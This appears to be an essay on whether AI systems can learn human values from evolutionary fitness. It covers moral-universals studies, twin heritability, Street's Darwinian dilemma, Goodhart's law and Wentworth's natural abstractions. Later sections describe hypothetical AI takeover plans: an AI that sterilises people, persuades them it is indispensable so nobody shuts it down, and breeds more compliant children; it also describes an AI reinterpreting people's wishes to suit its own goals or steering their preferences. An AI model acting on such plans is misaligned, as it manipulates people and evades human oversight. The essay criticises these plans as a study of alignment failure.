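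People who share a value can still disagree about what it requires. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other player preferred an equal split as fairer. Smith and Kurzban also gave examples of moral rules that seem unrelated to cooperation, such as the ban on killing cows in India, and Paul Bloom added rules about sex and the treatment of corpses. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review from 2021, likewise criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may serve cooperation, for example by helping people avoid infection, but agreed that this needed testing.

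A larger study, *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024), had similar results. It used software to read the reports on 256 societies and found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people made their living. But it drew on the same archive, so the larger sample does not remove the archive's defects. *Gods are watching and so what?*, which concerns belief in moralising gods, warns that studies of coded ethnographies suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

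Even a perfect score would not prove that the values are adaptations in Dearnaley's sense. Every society that keeps goods has to deal with theft, and people could have repeatedly invented similar rules without any gene for respecting property. Curry and colleagues' theory allows for culture as well as biology, but Dearnaley's proposal depends on the biological part, and a survey of what people praise cannot separate the two.

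### Neighbours and twins

Comparing societies can also give a misleading idea of where people's values differ. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires to measure how much people care about broad aims such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. Using surveys from dozens of countries, he and Ronald Fischer reported in 2011 that there was more agreement than disagreement between countries about which aims matter most. Most of the variation was between people in the same country.

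That is reassuring for anyone who feared that each culture has its own incompatible values, but it does not make an AI's task much easier. If a tenth of the variation in how people rate tradition lay between countries, an AI that adapted perfectly to each country's average would still miss the nine-tenths that lay within them. Questionnaires may also exaggerate agreement, because two people who both rate security as very important may want opposite policies on guns.

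Some of the variation between neighbours seems to be genetic. Researchers compare twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the variants that differ between people. If the correlation for some attitude is 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of its heritability is twice the difference, or 40%. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled half a century of twin studies covering 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Estimates for political attitudes are commonly around 40%.

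Critics object that parents and teachers may treat identical twins more alike, which would inflate the estimates, and a figure from one population may not hold in another. Even if the estimates are accurate, they give Dearnaley limited support. They suggest that genes influence values, as he assumes, but heritability measures differences between people, not what they have in common. Genes build human hands, but the heritability of the number of fingers is low, because nearly everyone is born with ten and most people with fewer have lost them in accidents. A value that evolution had fixed in everyone would also have a heritability near zero. A heritability of 40% for political attitudes means that genes help explain why people disagree, which is the commenter's point about blood types.

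### Internal stand-ins for fitness

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also derives values from natural selection but doubts that anyone could write them down. Animals have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it leads to death or fewer offspring. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. Pain makes it pull back from a thorn bush, and a cleverer animal avoids the bush just by imagining the pain. Each mechanism is a proxy for fitness and sometimes fails, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Selection removes animals whose mechanisms fail regularly, and the mechanisms become more refined over time.

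An animal does not combine all these signals into a single score. A hungry dieter eats without restraint and remembers the diet only afterwards. A deer may approach food until a twig cracks and fear overrides its appetite. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes organisms more robust, because competing values keep any one of them from being pursued to extremes, and a value that was just overridden can guide behavior when circumstances change.

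Dearnaley also denies that evolved values rank everything, but he would let an AI use one of the many complete utility functions that fit them. Heylighen holds that nobody can write a complete one, partly because there are too many possibilities for any computer to evaluate. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be written in 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways, and real life offers more possibilities than either.

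An AI cannot search this many possibilities for the best one, but it may still be possible to define which is best. A few lines of rules determine the result of every finished chess game, and programs play very well without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. Likewise, "count the surviving descendants" applies even to histories that nobody will ever list.

Heylighen's argument about how values interact is stronger. A shopper choosing between two products might care about safety, beauty, price and the effect on the environment. Nobody knows how much more safety should count than beauty, or whether the values can simply be added together, and the shopper is unaware of many of the standards that affect the choice. Nadia's loyalty and her enjoyment of family dinners raised the same problem. This is a good reason to expect that any utility function people write will leave out something they care about,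 although it does not prove that a complete function is impossible.

Heylighen therefore puts his hope in language models, which pick up values from human writing without anyone having to list them. He argues that because authors mostly write what their readers find acceptable, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as raw material. Dearnaley warns that a model trained to imitate people also learns their self-interest and fear of death, which developers then have to train out. Human writing contains plenty of both decency and ambition, so training on it does not determine which will guide the model's actions.

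### Why an origin is not a reason

Even if evolutionary psychology could explain every human value, that would not settle whether an AI should serve those values. Dearnaley says he avoids the problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is" because he makes only factual claims about what people tend to judge right. He means his recommendations as practical advice to readers who, like nearly everyone, do not want humanity to die out. One commenter accused him of hiding his moral views behind this wording. His distinction between practical advice and moral claims is fair for his warnings about extinction. It is harder to maintain for his definition of human values, because choosing what a powerful AI will aim at means deciding what it ought to do.

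The philosopher Sharon Street wrote a well-known argument about evolution and value, though it is easy to misuse here. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, does not claim that evolved values are false or worthless. Her target is realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or right hold independently of all our attitudes, including any that we would have after reflection. She begins from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. The influence is indirect, because selection shaped basic tendencies, such as the pull toward feeding one's young, and these in turn shaped the judgements that people now put into words. (She supposes that genes explain little or none of the variation in those worded judgements. The twin studies suggest that they explain more, but her argument does not depend on this.)

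A realist then has to say how selection is related to the independent truths:

- If there is no relation, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
- If there is a relation, the realist can say that ancestors who grasped the truth about value left more descendants. But a simpler explanation is available. Ancestors who felt that they had reason to protect their children protected them, and so had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was true.

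Street argues that we can't count on reflection to correct the course in the first case, because people can examine some of their values only by relying on others, and selection influenced those too. She concludes that we should keep our values and give up realism.

Dearnaley isn't a realist, so the dilemma does not apply to him. Street's point about reflection helps him a little, since it means that CEV has no value-free starting point either. But her simpler explanation also shows why a value's origin gives it no authority. A feeling spread if it led to behaviour that left more descendants, whether or not that behaviour was worth encouraging. Street imagines that humans had evolved more like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that are not their own. Men might then have felt that the circumstances called for killing a stepchild, and that feeling would have been a human value under Dearnaley's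 definition, at least as long as most people shared it.

We can also test the definition by imagining new discoveries about how humans evolved. Suppose biologists proved that the love of music was never an adaptation and is only a side effect of how the brain handles speech. Read literally, the definition would then no longer count music as a human value, and an AI would have no reason to protect it for its own sake. Hardly anyone would accept that. If biologists also proved that suspicion of foreigners was an adaptation, few people who had been trying to overcome their suspicion would stop trying. In both cases, people would judge the discovery by what they already cared about.

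An antirealist can explain this without appealing to independent truths. Street describes one view on which whether a person has a reason to do something depends on whether they would still think so after bringing all their value judgements into balance. On such a view, evolutionary history is evidence about where people's judgements come from and how hard those judgements are likely to be to change, but their authority comes from the person's own reflection.

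## Sperm banks and engineered children: what happens when the definition becomes a target

Dearnaley argued in *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* that AIs cannot learn human values without a definition of them. Suppose developers adopted an evolutionary definition and built a powerful AI to act on it. The AI would soon meet cases that no biologist has had to classify, including some it had created itself.

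In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure is useful because it correlates with something people care about, at least under the conditions in which they have observed it. Anyone trying to raise the measure has a reason to look for other conditions, where it rises without any increase in what people care about.

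In *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), a draft of principles for training an AI, Dearnaley writes that an AI that maximised people's evolutionary fitness directly might turn them into bacteria, because the same resources would then support vastly more of them. (One person weighs about as much as 70 quadrillion bacteria.) Biologists have never had to specify that a person's descendants must be human, because they always have been. Leaving this out does no harm in a forecast, but a machine that searches for the highest count of descendants would find the omission. Dearnaley therefore wants an AI to serve people's own aims, which only approximate their fitness.

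Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubts that every small mismatch between goals grows this way. Turner gives the example of a copy of Turner that differs only in also valuing coffee, at $40 a month, and finds it hard to believe that the two would become bitter enemies if one gained great power. That seems right, but the copy still cares about everything Turner cares about. A count of descendants omits nearly everything people care about, and an AI has no reason to preserve what its target omits.

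### The sperm bank test

Humans are a test case for what happens when a process selects hard for one quantity. Soares, who asked readers whether they would agree to be killed and replaced by a promoter of their genes, poses a gentler test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that better serves every function the enjoyment evolved for, such as leading you to settle where food is plentiful. If you worry that indifference to art will put off potential mates, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Soares would refuse the offer, though a fitness maximiser would accept it.

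One commenter objected that such answers prove little. People who said they would give up beauty for more descendants would seem repellent, so selection could have produced fitness maximisers who say they would refuse, and even believe it. Behaviour is better evidence, and another commenter pointed out that sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who wanted as many descendants as possible should be willing to pay the bank.

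A reader who had looked into this replied that sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants and that customers pass over many of the donors who get in. The banks also require regular visits and abstinence in between, which makes it harder to find a partner. These facts weaken the test but don't overturn it. If a bank accepts 5% of applicants and an accepted donor has ten children on average, applying produces an average of half a child. Applying takes some paperwork and a sample, yet few men have even had their sperm tested.

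Ben Pace made a similar point about women. A woman who bore a child every nine months throughout her fertile years could have about 50, but she has hundreds of thousands of eggs. Pace thought that, using surrogates, many women could have 50 to 100 children and a few could have tens of thousands, yet almost nobody tries to do this.

Shoshannah Tekofsky, a commenter who claimed to be fairly close to a fitness optimiser, replied that society would punish a woman who tried this and might shun her children. Tekofsky also knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind. Some, for example, lost fertile years waiting for a better partner.

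Rob Bensinger asked whether "quality" in this sense produces more descendants. Richer countries have lower birth rates, so a parent maximising fitness might do better to raise many poor children with few options in life. Bensinger added that even if this were false, parents who were maximising fitness should find the plan tempting and consider it seriously. Most parents would find it revolting, which suggests that they care about their children's happiness for its own sake.

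Tekofsky developed the argument in *some humans are fitness maximizers* but later marked the post as deprecated, after commenters pointed out that people were using "optimizer" in different senses. In Tekofsky's sense, people who know how to have more descendants but are too frightened to do it are still optimising, within the limits set by their fear. But if every contrary feeling counts as a limit, we can describe almost anyone as maximising almost anything. This follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's result about wants and planners. If optimising means pursuing a goal, as it ordinarily does, Soares is right about nearly everyone.

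### DNA, or any copied pattern?

Soares also asks parents whether they care that their children have genomes, and whether moving the children from bodies into computers would destroy almost everything of value. Turner objects that inclusive fitness is underdefined as a goal. It could concern only information written in DNA, or the same information in any form, including binary code. Throughout human evolution, people passed on this information only through DNA, so the history of selection fits both readings.

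The readings come apart as soon as somebody has the technology to separate them. Here are some things an AI might do for a woman who had asked it to increase her fitness:

| What the AI does | DNA copies | Copies of the information | Children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps her to have a daughter | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Doubles a stretch of her DNA 30 times in a test tube | About a billion | About a billion, of that stretch | 0 |
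| Saves her genome on a million hard drives | None | A million | 0 |
| Moves her daughter's mind into a computer and deletes the genome | None | None | 1, if the daughter still counts |

No biologist would count the test tube as reproductive success, because biologists know what they are using fitness to explain. An AI cannot get the same guidance from the history of selection. Some of Soares's readers said they cared about their children's genomes, and one thought that people without genomes would not be people. These are honest reports of what the readers value, but we cannot use them to decide which reading of fitness is correct.

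Soares agrees that evolution never specified anything about genomes, but finds this alarming because a powerful AI might treat people's wishes as equally unspecified. It could choose a reading that suited its own goals and dismiss any protest on the grounds that people had never been coherent enough to have clear goals.

Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a thought experiment in which trainers live among hunter-gatherers and try to make them want inclusive fitness by rewarding whatever leads to more surviving relatives. Their pupils would probably come to love children, feed their kin and seek status. These aims would all earn the reward, and the trainers could not easily tell them from a desire for fitness itself. If the trainers then taught genetics and rewarded people for professing to care about it, some would profess it for the reward. Even a sincere pupil would eventually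 have to ask whether genetic data stored on hard drives counted as fitness.

Another commenter, Quintin Pope, thinks such comparisons tell us little about AI. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not make them want it. Selection could only adjust how brains learn and what they find rewarding, which Pope compares to steering a plane to an airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage at take-off. He argues that training adjusts an AI's thinking directly, and that the AI will probably have a concept of human values during training. James Payor replied that training also adjusts a network without regard to how it gets its results, and that our ancestors did have related ideas, such as the power of one's family.

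Pope's point removes one obstacle, because developers have something to aim at if the AI already has the right concept. But they still have to get the AI to act on that concept rather than a similar one. The trainers' pupils, for example, might act on love of children instead.

### A success by whose count?

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI on LessWrong, sees the same history as a triumph. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score above 10,000. That is about right if we count individuals, since there are over eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Contraception does not change Cannell's view, because he thinks only the final score matters. He argues that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find ruins of cities built by intelligent species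 that died out, and we have not.

In a footnote, Cannell dismisses arguments about the exact definition of fitness as "irrelevant and uninteresting", because humans do well on any reasonable definition. The commenter TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene helps its carriers a little, but each copy slightly harms every member of the species. The gene will spread to everyone, even if the species then goes extinct.

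Another reader objected that most people would call this an evolutionary failure. By TekhneMakre's measure, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. If they died too, the gene's share would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

Both objections show that the definition matters more than Cannell allows. Average relative fitness within a population is always 1, so the human species cannot succeed or fail by that measure. Another commenter noted that cattle do even better than humans by total body mass, because people breed them for food. An AI that judged humanity's success by such a total could count a future in which people lived like cattle as a success.

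Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell pointed out that some individuals do pursue fitness, such as men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for trivial pay, or who commit serious crimes to father more children. Others have no children, but he thinks the outcome for the whole population is what matters. TekhneMakre accepted that a few such people exist, but replied that many people deliberately avoid having children they could raise. TekhneMakre also felt revulsion at the idea of a human race made up only of copies of oneself, and expected others would too.

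TekhneMakre eventually stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution makes no plans and has no long-run goals for people to depart from. Sotala takes a similar view in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. TekhneMakre kept a narrower claim, that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce an agent that pursues another. The growth of the human population to eight billion is consistent with this claim, because people's pursuit of their own aims happened to multiply their genes as they gained technology, and may not always do so. Cannell answers that we should learn from what has happened rather than from forecasts.

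Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs, because individuals' odd aims partly cancel out in a large population. A single AI that suddenly took over would be more like one medieval person with magical power over everybody. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that a world remade to that person's wishes would still score reasonably well on fitness. He accepted that this left a high risk of disaster, but he thought such a takeover unlikely.

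### Children of everyone and no one

Constitutional AI is a method from Anthropic for training a model to follow a written document called a constitution. Dearnaley thinks Anthropic's current constitution is excellent but neglects some topics, and he wrote his draft to fill those gaps. Its principles are in the first person, as if an aligned AI were describing itself. The draft describes the AI as part of humanity's extended phenotype, as a dam is part of a beaver's, and rules out taking even a very small avoidable risk of human extinction.

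In the comments on *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a critic imagined a plan that seemed to break none of these principles. The AI sterilises everyone, makes them immortal, and persuades them that they need it to solve the fertility problem, so that nobody shuts it down. Then it mass-produces children with superior genomes, no clear kin, and preferences that are easier for an AI to satisfy.

Dearnaley replied that evolutionary terms have precise meanings that rule this out. Beavers' dams do not sterilise and replace the beavers. He said that if a species becomes sterile and something else replaces it, all its members have zero fitness, with "no debatable wiggle room".

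He is right if fitness means number of offspring. But fitness depends on survival as well as reproduction, and in most species biologists must count both. Suppose accidents kill one in 2,000 sterile immortals each year. The population then multiplies by 0.9995 a year, and half of it is still alive after nearly 1,400 years. Dearnaley accurately describes the plan as "a slow boat to extinction" for the species, but the yearly factor is still 0.9995, while the number of offspring is zero. These two measures agree for every mortal animal and differ here because the people are immortal.

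The critic then explained that the new children would be human. They could have children with existing people, and their genomes would contain no new mutations, so enough shuffling of existing genes could have produced them naturally. The critic asked how much having two or three children in the traditional way would matter to anyone's inclusive fitness if an AI also made a trillion people by remixing the genes of ten billion.

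If we count total genetic material and the AI uses everyone's genes equally, each adult contributes the equivalent of 100 whole genomes, scattered in tiny pieces across the trillion engineered children. A parent of three ordinary children contributes the equivalent of one and a half, because each child carries half of that parent's genome.

| What we count for one adult | Three ordinary children | The remixed trillion |
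| --- | --- | --- |
| Offspring in the usual sense | 3 | 0 |
| Gene copies, in whole genomes | 1.5 | 100 |
| Share of the gene pool | Unchanged, if everyone has three | Unchanged |
| Relatedness to each new person | One half | Zero |

Relatedness is zero because each new person is no more likely than anyone else to carry that adult's variants. So the plan is a catastrophe, a great success or neutral, depending on the measure. Biologists can usually switch between these measures without trouble because, in nature, gene copies reach the next generation through parents.

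Dearnaley answered that without kin relations, everyone's relative fitness would be zero. This is impossible if relative fitness means share of the gene pool, because the shares always add up to 100%. He also said that most people would be upset, since many want descendants who are genetically theirs. That objection is much better, but it appeals to what people want and doesn't depend on any definition of fitness.

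He also proposes a safeguard in case civilisation collapses: humans must stay able to live as hunter-gatherers, as farmers and in an industrial society without AI. This would prevent an AI from breeding people who were helpless without it, but not from breeding strong, resourceful people who approved of its decisions.

The critic also worried that the draft lets an AI weigh the fitness of the species against that of individuals. Its goals would align with humanity's as a whole, but not always with each person's. Since most people are not trying to have as many children as possible, the AI might persuade some to have fewer for the good of the species, and persuasion can easily turn into coercion. A definition of individual fitness gives no rule for weighing one person's fitness against the species' future.

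### The same result by consent

The critic next asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about the draft. Claude's answer agreed that the draft excluded the original plan, but gave a slower version that it would allow:

1. People ask an AI for help with having children, and it helps them.
2. Parents use its genetic screening to choose embryos for health and mental traits.
3. People choose treatments that lengthen their healthy lives.
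4. Families become smaller, later and more scattered, so kin networks weaken. The AI did not cause this and does not resist it, because resisting would interfere with people's choices.
5. After three or four generations, the population has shifted toward whatever traits the AI recommended, perhaps including being easier to cooperate with.

Suppose embryo choice raised cooperativeness by 0.2 standard deviations in each generation. After four generations, the average person would be more cooperative than about 79% of people today. No one would have been lied to or sterilised, and each child would have two biological parents.

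Measuring fitness would not reveal a problem here. A child gets half of its genes from each parent whichever embryo they choose, so any healthy embryo adds equally to the parents' fitness. If we instead measure the fitness of gene variants, the ones the AI recommends are fitter because they leave more copies. The AI has the same role as the breeder who liked pale moths, so whatever it prefers will count as well adapted to the new conditions.

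Dearnaley summarised the slow version as "we choose, with AI assistance, to genetically engineer ourselves for improved emotional intelligence". He thought it might be acceptable and that most post-humanists, who favour changing human nature by technology, would welcome it. But he was still very worried about the mutable values problem he had described earlier, in which AIs alter the values they are supposed to follow. His only solution was to keep people adapted to their earlier environments, and he was unsure whether that would be enough.

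Consent helps less than it seems to, because the AI would also influence what parents wanted. Kanwal and Tran point to evidence that people form their preferences partly through interaction, particularly with technology that adapts to them. They propose that alignment should steer preferences as they develop rather than satisfy a fixed set. That describes the parents' situation well, but somebody still has to choose which preferences to steer them toward.

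According to Claude's answer, the draft's deepest flaw is that every important safeguard relies on the AI's own judgement. The AI would decide what counts as an existential risk, what humanity wants overall and when to override an individual. The exchange about fitness supports this criticism. If even the word Dearnaley chose for its precision has several meanings, an AI applying it has to choose one.

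### Learning the concept from its use

Anyone who hears about the sterilising AI knows at once that the plan is terrible, without calculating anyone's fitness. Perhaps an AI could know this in the same way, without needing a definition. This is the best reply to the difficulties so far, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a version of it in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

Wentworth's main example is trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but nothing in it would mark which molecules made up a tree. Yet neural networks trained only to predict, without being given a definition of a tree, often end up with a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

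He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away. Knowing that a tree is an oak tells you something about other oaks, while the exact positions of its molecules make no detectable difference across the valley. A system with limited capacity cannot keep track of every molecule, so it predicts best by using such summaries. Different systems should arrive at much the same ones.

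Human values, like the biology of a tree, are a tangle of evolved heuristics. Even so, in 2020 Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values.

The AI would also have to act on that representation. Wentworth imagines developers training it further with feedback about what people want. The feedback is only a proxy, but the AI's existing concept of human values may be the easiest way for it to predict that feedback. For this to work, the feedback must be good enough to pick out human values but too noisy for the AI to learn the quirks of the people giving it. Wentworth admits that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the concept was there, and the whole path about 10%.

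Dearnaley relies on a similar idea. He calls a constitution a "verbal pointer" to concepts that a language model has already learned from trillions of words of human writing. Because the model has learned what the words mean, he says, even a short instruction to be as harmless and ethical as possible works surprisingly well. He had urged the critic to ask Claude about the sterilisation plan, confident that it would explain why the plan was wrong. But a model can condemn forced sterilisation because people have written about it as a crime, so its answer would not show that the evolutionary definition had contributed to it.

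Wentworth's quick test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually grasp what you mean from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thinks human values clearly pass, whereas people usually misunderstand evolutionary fitness until they see the definition. If he is right, it may be unnecessary to define values formally, as biologists do with fitness.

Learned concepts have unclear edges too. One reader of Wentworth's post predicted that two networks with different training would disagree about whether logs, saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees count as trees. Others noted that a model will learn human values alongside several similar concepts, such as what people say they value and what makes them smile. These mostly agree in everyday cases. But the feedback consists largely of what people say, so it may fit one of the similar concepts better than it fits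 human values. An AI that pursued that concept hard enough would run into Goodhart's law again. Wentworth has since become less certain that human values are a natural abstraction, but more confident that the things people value, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions.

Some evidence from 2025 suggests that language models can match people's moral judgements in familiar cases and miss them in altered ones. Sarah Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' ratings then differed noticeably from people's, even for a model that other researchers had trained specifically on the results of psychology experiments. The models also gave very different answers from one another on the new items. Today's models are much stronger and may notice changes in meaning that the tested models missed, so the result is better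 evidence that familiar cases are a poor test than that models cannot learn the concept.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve what a model learns from by deriving the principles of an AI's constitution from people's own reasons and values, since it is unclear how else to choose the principles fairly and with wide participation. Reasons should carry over to new cases better than bare choices do. For instance, "I want my children to be related to me" counts against the remixed trillion, even if the person who said it had never imagined that case.

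It does not count against the slow version, in which the children are related to their parents. An AI also can't learn whether such cases are good from how people use the word "good", because people have hardly begun to discuss them and may not agree when they do. The critic told Dearnaley that wonderful and terrible futures are often so similar that the same words accurately describe both. Even an AI that had learned the concept of human values perfectly might have to report that the concept does not yet contain an answer to this question.
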